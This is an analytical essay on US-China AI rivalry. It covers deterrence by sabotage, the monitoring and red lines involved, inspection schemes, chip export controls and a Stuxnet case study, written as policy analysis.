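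The United States and China also face different difficulties in monitoring each other. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing advanced models, many of them with poor security. That gives Chinese spies a lot to watch but fairly easy access. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, but many publish their models, which any American can then study. However, a published model shows what a company could do some months ago, and the company doesn't have to publish its best one.

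### Missed advances and false alarms

Arnold describes two ways monitoring can fail. American spies might miss a powerful new model design in China and so do nothing while China builds superintelligence. Or they might notice China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and set off an unnecessary attack.

Simple arithmetic shows how common the second mistake could be. Suppose American officials initially think there is a 5% chance that China has begun a recursion. Their monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a recursion is under way and in 10% of cases where none is. These numbers are illustrative but not especially pessimistic.

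In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real recursion, and the monitoring would catch 40 of them. The other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. Of the 135 alarms, 40 would be correct, or about 30%.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitoring caught every recursion, an alarm would be right only about 34% of the time. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% instead would raise that figure to 68%. An agency worried about mistaken attacks should therefore put more effort into learning what harmless projects look like than into finding extra signs of danger. False alarms also accumulate. If the agency makes a new assessment every month, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, it has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no recursion.

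Whether a 30% chance is enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake would be. If an attack were certain to work, it would be worth making whenever ignoring a real recursion was more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A leader who expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy the country would put the ratio much higher, and might not even wait for an alarm. Even without an alarm, there is a 1.2% chance that the monitoring has missed a recursion. By the same reasoning, a leader who thinks a missed recursion is 100 times worse than a mistaken attack would attack anyway.

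Few governments would follow the arithmetic that far, but it shows that high stakes can make evidence almost irrelevant. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon likewise argue from nuclear history that the graver the possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to keep worst cases out of their planning. Arnold fears that this could lead to a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

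A ladder offers a partial answer, since a government can respond to weak evidence with a mild measure. If a mistake would do little harm, a 30% chance that the target is guilty may be enough. But governments are also tempted to use mild measures often, and in this example 95 of the 135 targets would be innocent. They would probably hide their work better after being sabotaged, making the next assessment less reliable.

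### Where to draw the red line

A government could reduce the guesswork by announcing what it will not tolerate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put the red line at an intelligence recursion, which they think would clearly justify disruption. They also say that most leading AI companies are planning for one. If China adopted this red line, it would therefore be refusing to tolerate something that American companies openly intend to do.

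The trigger for a response was easier to define for nuclear weapons than it is for AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is a single unmistakable event, which the victim can see in time to respond. They find nothing comparable in AI development.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a red line works only if the rival cannot get what it wants without crossing it. The deterring state must also be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. He thinks a recursion fails these tests, partly because it might go too fast for anyone to respond.

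His next objection is that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. For instance, a company might let AI write most of its code, then choose the experiments, then interpret the results, until humans only approve a list of plans each morning. The company could truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous, and even its managers might struggle to say when it had become so in practice.

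Moving the line back to the ability to conduct a recursion would give more warning, but Abecassis doubts that anyone could predict when a model will have it. Developers cannot predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. A model's abilities can also grow after training, when developers give it new tools or refine it further. A foreign government would have to judge all of this from stolen messages in which the developers themselves may be guessing.

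Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a state can threaten to punish a recursion only if it would be able to detect one, and it needs the inspections to do that. He suggests that the state could instead threaten other targets, such as the rival's ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail.

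A government could instead treat a refusal to admit inspectors as the red line, since a refusal is easy to observe. But states have many reasons to keep foreigners out of secret buildings, and an AI company would also have commercial ones. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, since the United States invaded in 2003 after years of disputes over weapons inspections and found no stockpiles of the weapons it was looking for.

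Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require an exact line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Governments can clarify their lines through talks, and if talks fail, a mild early measure can show that the rival has crossed one. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

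Ambiguity probably makes some leaders more cautious, but the power-grid example does not fit AI research very well. A state that shuts down a power grid knows what it has done and is unsure only how the victim will respond. A company that automates a little more of its research each month can start an inadvertent escalation, because it may not realise that it has done anything its rival objects to, and its government may know even less.

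An early act of sabotage is also a poor way to mark the line if the saboteur stays anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja say elsewhere in their essay that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible, and that may be true of the general risk of sabotage. But training runs often go wrong by themselves, and engineers who discover damage may not know which of their activities provoked it. To mark a line, the saboteur has to admit the act, at least privately, and say what the rival should stop doing, which means the measure is no longer fully covert.

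### Drawing the line at chips

Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The aim would be to prevent advanced AI development altogether, without waiting to find out which projects turn dangerous. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Such a line would be much easier to monitor. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. They think that no country could secretly build a plant for frontier AI chips today, and that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its destination, even if the agreement covered very small groups of chips.

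The line has drawbacks beyond the delay. Both countries already have data centres far larger than any cautious line would allow. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia is about eight times the minimum size that satellites can reliably find, so a line at that minimum would require its owner to dismantle it, or at least to accept monitoring. Most activity that crossed the line would also be harmless. Officials would rarely be wrong about whether someone had built a large data centre, but they would not know whether its owner was building superintelligence or selling cloud services, so they would in effect treat both as forbidden.

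The right threshold would also fall as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. MIRI researchers have proposed a draft agreement that requires registration of any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which suggests they think the limit may have to be quite low.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argued in July 2026 that arms control methods which count and cap weapons do not suit AI. It reasoned that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over the computing power, factories, people and energy that go into it. This argument seems stronger against counting AI models than against counting chips, since computing power and factories are among the inputs NIPP lists. However, arms control inspectors have never had to track an input that so much of the economy wants to buy.

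The chip line seems better suited to an agreement than to a threat. Two governments could jointly monitor a handful of suppliers. If one government tried to enforce the limit alone, it would be threatening violence over ordinary industrial investment. In China's case, the most important factories are in Taiwan, where any threat would raise fears of a war over Taiwan itself.

### When watching becomes attacking

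Monitoring is supposed to leave the rival's project unharmed. Satellite monitoring does, but breaking into a computer network may not. To read a developer's messages and code, a hacker usually needs the same access as a trusted employee, which often also allows them to alter or delete files. The victim may be able to work out what the intruder copied, but it cannot know whether the intruder has orders to do damage or will receive them later.

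A victim that finds a rival government's hacker would be right to suspect preparation for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals' AI projects and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when little is at stake. If the same government does both, finding one of its hackers proves very little about which job the hacker was doing.

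Investigators can sometimes infer an intrusion's purpose from its target. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators. Officials concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services, largely because their choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. That reasoning does not help an AI company. Its network is full of valuable secrets, so a thief, a monitor checking for a recursion and a saboteur would all go to much the same places.

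A state could avoid suspicion by using only satellites, sales records and other methods that cannot damage anything, but those methods cannot detect a recursion. Even the electricity data that Parshall recommends would raise suspicion if a foreign government stole it, because breaking into an electricity company to read its meters looks very much like preparing a blackout.

Monitoring can also turn into theft. Arnold notes how little separates spying on a rival's progress from stealing its secrets to get ahead. A comment posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a model is a kind of attack under MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the two states. On that view, copying a model to find out how dangerous it is would already be a step up the escalation ladder.

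When a developer discovers an intruder, it will probably improve its security. The rival then loses its best source of information, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, and may wonder what the developer is hiding. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow tolerated some spying because it reassured them both. Arnold thinks it is an open question whether either government would accept spying on AI projects, where the secrets are so valuable.

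### Inspection by agreement

Inspectors who arrive by agreement avoid part of this problem, because the host knows who they are and can watch what they touch. They could also rule out many false alarms. Suppose that, in the earlier example, inspectors visited the site after each of the 135 alarms, confirmed all 40 real recursions and cleared nine in ten of the harmless projects. About 50 alarms would remain, roughly 80% of them correct.

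Panda and McKeon caution that people who borrow ideas from nuclear inspection often confuse two tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. Arms control inspectors check whether rivals are keeping an agreement, and they may have very intrusive inspection rights or none at all. A deal between Washington and Beijing would be an arms control agreement, though inspectors might use the Agency's methods in individual data centres.

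Research on AI inspection has advanced furthest for chips at known locations. Koopmanschap and Barten think that resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work could together prevent cheating at such a site. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the chips switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but says visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites researchers who think it is not yet feasible to carry out the strictest level of checking, which includes taking hardware samples apart and watching continuously for deception.

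Secret data centres remain the harder problem. Parshall estimates that training a very large model at one hidden site within two years would take about 20,000 H100s. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to disguise that many. If the developer spread the chips among many small clusters behind other companies' electricity meters, inspectors would have to visit far more sites, about 30,000 a year in many of Parshall's scenarios. The US government already carries out a similar number of workplace-safety inspections.

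Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which summarises a proposed US-Chinese agreement, gives an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million. The plan's *additional research for plan a* reports substantial uncertainty about secret projects.

Even very good technology would not settle how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government's number reflected how much doubt and foreign spying it would tolerate rather than a seismological calculation.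 The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He expects three problems to reinforce one another. Inspectors checking how a data centre uses its chips may also learn which sites do military work and where the bottlenecks are, so the host restricts what they can see. Better AI analysis lets inspectors infer more from the information they get, including records collected years earlier, which gives the host another reason to hold back. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite the remaining doubt as grounds for demanding more access, which makes the host even warier.

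Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The equipment should show inspectors whether the host is complying without revealing its other secrets, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks of secrets in six narrow tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that such methods could work against a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that AI-assisted inspections will help, whereas Arnold objects that MAIM should not depend on tools that may arrive too late.

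Daley wants the two countries to test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades. He also insists that inspections be fast, because discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model doesn't provide a useful warning. Computing power may not remain a good thing to measure, since developers can already improve a model's performance without another training run by letting it reason for longer.

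He thinks such an agreement is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a large lead would be decisive, the leading country has little reason to warn its rival. MAIM assumes that a lead could be decisive, so the governments that take it most seriously may be the hardest to persuade to accept inspections.

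## Denying chips, tools and models

A government can deny a rival AI chips, the machines that make them, and access to domestic companies' best AI models, even if it cannot get inspectors into the rival's data centres. Input denial needs no spies, hackers or soldiers, because the government acts only on companies that its own laws can reach. The United States is well placed to use it because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Washington claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

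### American controls in late 2026

Washington began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules have changed often since then, partly because Chinese buyers kept finding ways around them. Early rules, for example, limited how fast chips could exchange data with one another. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that manufacturers could understate this speed or make it adjustable after the sale. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

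In early December 2026 the main rules for China were as follows.

| Input | American rule | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Chips more powerful than Nvidia's H200 | Licence required, normally refused | October 2022 |
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Licence required | October 2022 |
| Advanced chips for Chinese companies' foreign branches | Licence required, normally refused | November 2023 |
| H200s and weaker chips | Licence decided case by case | January 2026 |
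| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent in large numbers | Licence required | November 2026 |
| Weights of advanced closed models | No specific control | November 2026 |

The H200 rule was a step down the ladder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on a measure of processing performance and stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800. The seller must show that American customers have enough supply, and its shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples before export.

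Renting chips remained easier than buying them, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as the "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. A Chinese developer could train a model on rented American chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign branches needed licences for the chips they bought, but did not cover rentals.

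A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the details. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks buyers there might pass chips on to China.

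A group of 760 chips draws less than a megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect. Washington therefore depends on data-centre owners to identify their customers and report them honestly.

### Tracing chips and switching them off

A chip could help enforce the controls by reporting its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from there. A slow reply would prove nothing, because a poor connection could also cause it. The check would not reveal who was using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company was renting it.

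Manufacturers could go further and build chips that stop working unless they receive a new digital permit every few weeks, or that can be shut down by remote command. An ordinary export ban may take years to have a serious effect, but a government that could disable chips might halt a training run within weeks or even the same day. Letting a permit lapse is arguably still withholding a service, while remotely shutting down a foreign data centre looks more like a cyberattack. The data centre's owner would probably see little difference between the two.

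Buyers would also have good reason to avoid chips with a feature that gives Washington power over them after export, and the feature is of little use if China stops buying the chips. In July 2025, after American proposals to add tracking to exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

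### Who decides on access to models

American companies largely decide for themselves which foreigners may use their models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and a November rule removed the control.

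Chinese developers can benefit from an American model without having its weights by using distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher testifying to a US House committee, said distillation campaigns run through networks of accounts that conceal where they come from. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun sharing information to stop these campaigns. Chan added that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress.

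A company that blocks these accounts may only be protecting its business, but Chinese officials could easily see the decision as part of the government's campaign, particularly if it came in the same month as a new chip rule.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. The figure leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world total. The difference helps explain why Washington turned its attention to rentals.

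The American lead over China is larger in computing power than in number of AI chips, because American chips are more powerful on average. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one.

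These ratios do not measure the effect of the controls, because China would probably have less computing power anyway. Its companies have much less money. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the effect more directly by comparing two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies may rent chips through American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington enforces its limits on rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The stricter policy would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the outcome also depends heavily on China's own chip factories.

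| American computing power as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 17 | 5 |

A loose policy with struggling Chinese factories leaves the same gap as a strict policy with successful ones, which is a good argument for concentrating on chipmaking equipment. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises Janet Egan and Michelle Nie's argument that withholding chips limits what China can acquire today, while withholding equipment limits what it can produce for years.

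The evidence on those factories is mixed. Chan reports that Chinese-made chips had 41% of China's market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. China cannot buy ASML's best machines, so its factories have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

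In April 2026 Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. That seems a small gap after more than three years of controls, though it might have been smaller still without them. He thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run.

### Japan's oil in 1941

Input denial could reasonably go on the lowest rung, perhaps even below espionage. A state generally has the right to decide what its own companies sell, and an embargo is public, kills no one and is easy to lift.

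The opposing view is that the target may see denial as strangulation and decide to strike while it still can. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists an attempt to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries among the aims of the controls. China's foreign ministry called November's rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

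Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 after losing its main supply of oil. That July its army, which had been fighting in China for four years, moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British and Dutch colonies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to end oil sales completely. The order allowed officials to license some sales, but they never released the money to pay for them. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had reserves for perhaps two years. Its naval leaders argued that every month of waiting made them weaker. On 7 December, little more than four months after the freeze, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor as it began to invade Southeast Asia, where it hoped to seize the oil fields of the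 Dutch East Indies.

The embargo was open and non-violent, and Roosevelt could have lifted it at any time. That did little to reassure Japanese leaders, because the United States wanted them to withdraw from China as well as Indochina, and they preferred a war they knew they might lose.

A chip embargo is less dangerous in some respects than the oil embargo on Japan was. Chips keep working for years, so a country that is cut off does not run out of them as quickly as it would run out of oil. China also makes some of its own chips. And while Japan could hope to capture oil wells and use them, China could not count on running Taiwan's chip factories after an invasion without foreign parts and expertise.

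But Chinese leaders could still feel that time was running out. If they thought the United States was months away from an intelligence recursion, a widening gap in computing power might alarm them as much as shrinking oil reserves alarmed Japan. The situations would be more alike if the chips needed regular permits, because a country could run out of permits much as a navy runs out of fuel.

China has not attacked anyone over the controls since 2022. This is weak evidence that strict controls would be safe, because Chinese companies have been able to smuggle chips or rent them abroad for most of that time. This access made the controls less effective and may also have made them easier for China to tolerate.

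### China's rare-earth restrictions

China has retaliated with its own export controls. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets. When Washington tightened its chip controls in December 2024, Beijing quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

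The dispute grew that autumn. At the end of September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. In October China announced much broader controls, including some on goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States has long claimed similar powers over foreign-made chips.

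Both governments then backed down. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended its blacklist rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China paused its October controls for a year. China has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It never lifted the licensing requirement for the original seven elements, two of which are critical for the magnets in electric cars and missiles.

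November's chip-rental rule strained the truce. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Yet about a week later, news came that the ministry had extended a separate suspension of its restrictions on mineral exports to the United States. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 27 January 2027. Beijing may have been saving its retaliation for trade talks, and it would not have to wait long because both suspensions expire that month.

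So far the rare-earth dispute has gone much as one would expect on a low rung, with both sides keeping to trade measures that they could suspend within weeks. But the Chinese restrictions threatened carmakers and arms manufacturers that had nothing to do with AI, which widened the conflict beyond chips. The restrictions may also have made Washington more cautious. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep the United States from committing fully to strict controls.

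"Export controls" therefore seems too broad for a single rung. A ban on the newest chips belongs near the bottom if the target can buy older ones and knows what would get the ban lifted. If every supplier cut China off when Chinese leaders thought American superintelligence was close, that would belong far higher, perhaps near rung 20, where Kahn put his worldwide embargo.

### What denial gives up

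Denial gains time, which is valuable if governments use it. Rhodium Group describes an argument from Anthropic and others that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. On this view, strict controls on China would make it safer for American companies to be careful.

Denying chips to a rival delays it but also makes it harder to monitor. Companies applying to sell H200s to China have to give the US government a list of remote users there and explain how the buyer will screen its customers. The government gets no such information about chips made in Huawei's factories. *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to pool its chips in huge clusters and perhaps hide them at sites such as aluminium smelters, which already use so much electricity that a data centre would not stand out. It warns that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances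 one or two years late, when it could be too late to intervene. The export controls are only partly to blame, since China has wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan says they greatly accelerated the effort to build one.

A government that has already stopped selling something also cannot threaten to stop. Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026, argued for keeping China dependent on American computing power. His argument has some merit, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable. But Beijing is trying to end that dependence whatever its developers prefer, and it could stockpile chips before a crisis, since the United States cannot take back those it has sold.

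Renting out chips gives a supplier more leverage than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes and the customer keeps no hardware, though it does keep any model it has already trained. The looser of Rhodium Group's two policies would preserve this leverage by sending Chinese customers to American cloud providers, but it would leave China with far more computing power in 2030 than strict controls would.

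Denying supplies can also make a rival more willing to attack. A Chinese company that trains its models in American-run data centres would lose its own work if those data centres were disabled, which gives Beijing a reason to leave them alone. Cutting the company off removes that reason. If Beijing then concluded that China could not catch up, sabotaging the American project to slow it down would become more attractive.

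## Covert sabotage

A state that cannot slow a rival enough by withholding chips may secretly try to sabotage the rival's AI project. Unlike an embargo, sabotage can affect chips the rival already owns or makes itself.

Covert sabotage can hide the attacker's identity or the attack itself. If gunmen kill a scientist, everyone knows there was an attack, and the only question is who ordered it. But a developer whose sabotaged training run produces a disappointing model may never suspect an attack. Whether sabotage can deter anyone depends a good deal on which of the two is hidden.

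### What a saboteur could spoil

An AI project needs people, data, software, hardware, and a steady supply of power and cooling. Problems with all of these sometimes arise without sabotage, so a saboteur can hope the victim will assume an innocent cause. The recovery times below are rough judgements.

| Target | Effect on the project | Innocent explanation | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Key staff leave or stop trusting one another | Bad management | Months |
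| Data | The model learns less, or learns the wrong things | Poor-quality sources | Days to months |
| Software | Training fails or produces a weaker model | A bug | Days to months |
| Hardware | Chips fail or make errors | Manufacturing faults | Days, or months if chips are scarce |
| Power and cooling | Chips stop or overheat | Worn-out equipment | Hours to months |

Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to work because the leading AI developers depend on hardware worth billions of dollars, most have lax security, and any that stopped to fix it would fall behind their competitors. Saboteurs also benefit because nobody can predict exactly how good a new model will be, so its developers may blame their own ideas if it turns out worse than they hoped.

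Abecassis of MIRI thinks sabotage would cause only delay. Developers measure a model's performance closely throughout training, so they would probably notice interference early enough to limit the loss by returning to a saved copy. A saboteur therefore wants damage too small to show up in daily measurements but large enough to ruin the result, and it is hard to be sure of both.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes a similar trade-off in cyber operations generally. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), he argues that an attacker who wants more speed, intensity or control usually has to accept less of the other two. Jason Healey, another cyber specialist, replies that repeated operations can together achieve more than any single one.

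Hardware is hard to sabotage on a large scale. A developer may use several kinds of chips in buildings run by different companies, and operators who notice trouble in one place can switch off the rest. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can move its training elsewhere.

In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small. The pattern would hurt whichever country was behind. If the leader is 24 months from its goal and the follower 30, and sabotage slows each by a fifth, they will arrive after 30 and 37.5 months, so the gap grows from 6 months to 7.5. The follower can catch up only if it slows the leader more than the leader slows it.

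Delay may still be worthwhile if the two governments use the time to negotiate. Delaney's argument for MAIM, for example, requires only a six-month setback.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented case of secret sabotage against a strategic technology is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Much of the inside information about the Stuxnet operation comes from anonymous officials who spoke to the journalist David Sanger.

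In 2006 President George W. Bush wanted to slow Iran's uranium enrichment but had few good options. European governments disagreed about sanctions, the Iraq war had ruined Bush's credibility on other countries' weapons, and Israel increasingly wanted to bomb the enrichment plant at Natanz. American officials proposed to damage the plant through the computers that controlled its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reprinted by D'Ascanio (2015), describes how the planners mapped the plant's control systems, then tested a computer worm on centrifuges that Libya had given up. At Natanz the worm changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while operators in the control room saw recordings of normal readings. One planner said the Iranians would blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence".

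An earlier version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough of them to make the operators suspicious.

The worst damage seems to have come around the end of 2009. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses United Nations inspectors' records to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at that time. Abecassis writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The 11% figure seems to come from dividing 1,000 by the 8,692 centrifuges that Iran had installed by November 2009. But a third of those machines were idle, so the worm could not have broken them by changing their speed. Nearly all the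 visible damage was in one of the two modules then in use, and Albright and colleagues do not know whether the worm ever reached the other.

| Centrifuges at Natanz | Number | 1,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All those installed, November 2009 | 8,692 | 12% |
| The two modules in use, November 2009 | 5,904 | 17% |
| Those spinning in mid-2010, by Sanger's account | 5,000 | 20% |
| The module with most of the damage | 2,952 | 34% |

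For the share of centrifuges within Stuxnet's reach that the worm broke, 17% to 34% is a better estimate than 11%. However, up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges failed in a normal year, so some of the 1,000 that broke would have failed anyway. Albright and colleagues also call Stuxnet only a reasonable explanation for the breakages, since they could not rule out bad manufacturing.

In the summer of 2010 a programming error let the worm spread from an engineer's computer to the internet, and security experts in Belarus found it. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a technical analysis of the worm, concludes that the attackers grew less careful about secrecy as the campaign went on. President Obama let the attacks continue despite the leak, and Sanger's sources say that another version disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges within weeks. The inspectors' counts do not clearly support this. Between May and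 late August the number of centrifuge groups in operation fell only from 31 to 29, or by about 330 machines, though Iran might have replaced other disabled machines between the counts.

### Iran's recovery and revenge

While the Iranians were looking for the cause, they fired staff and took working centrifuges out of service. They also replaced broken machines quickly. A diplomat told Warrick (*Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*) that the Iranians were determined to keep the inspectors' reports from showing any fall in production. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enrichment, and President Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges.

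Estimates of the delay vary widely. Sanger reported an internal government estimate of 18 months to two years, but said that some outside experts disagreed, according to GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012). By 2016, he put it at "only a year or so" in The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*. Albright's institute concluded in early 2011 that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of damage inconclusive and thinks the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

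These estimates partly measure different things. The officials were comparing Iran's progress with what it might have achieved without the worm, which nobody can observe, and they had an obvious reason to give a high figure. The stockpile is easier to measure, but its size doesn't indicate how many centrifuges Iran would otherwise have built. A delay of about a year in the plant's expansion, with little effect on its output, would fit most of the evidence.

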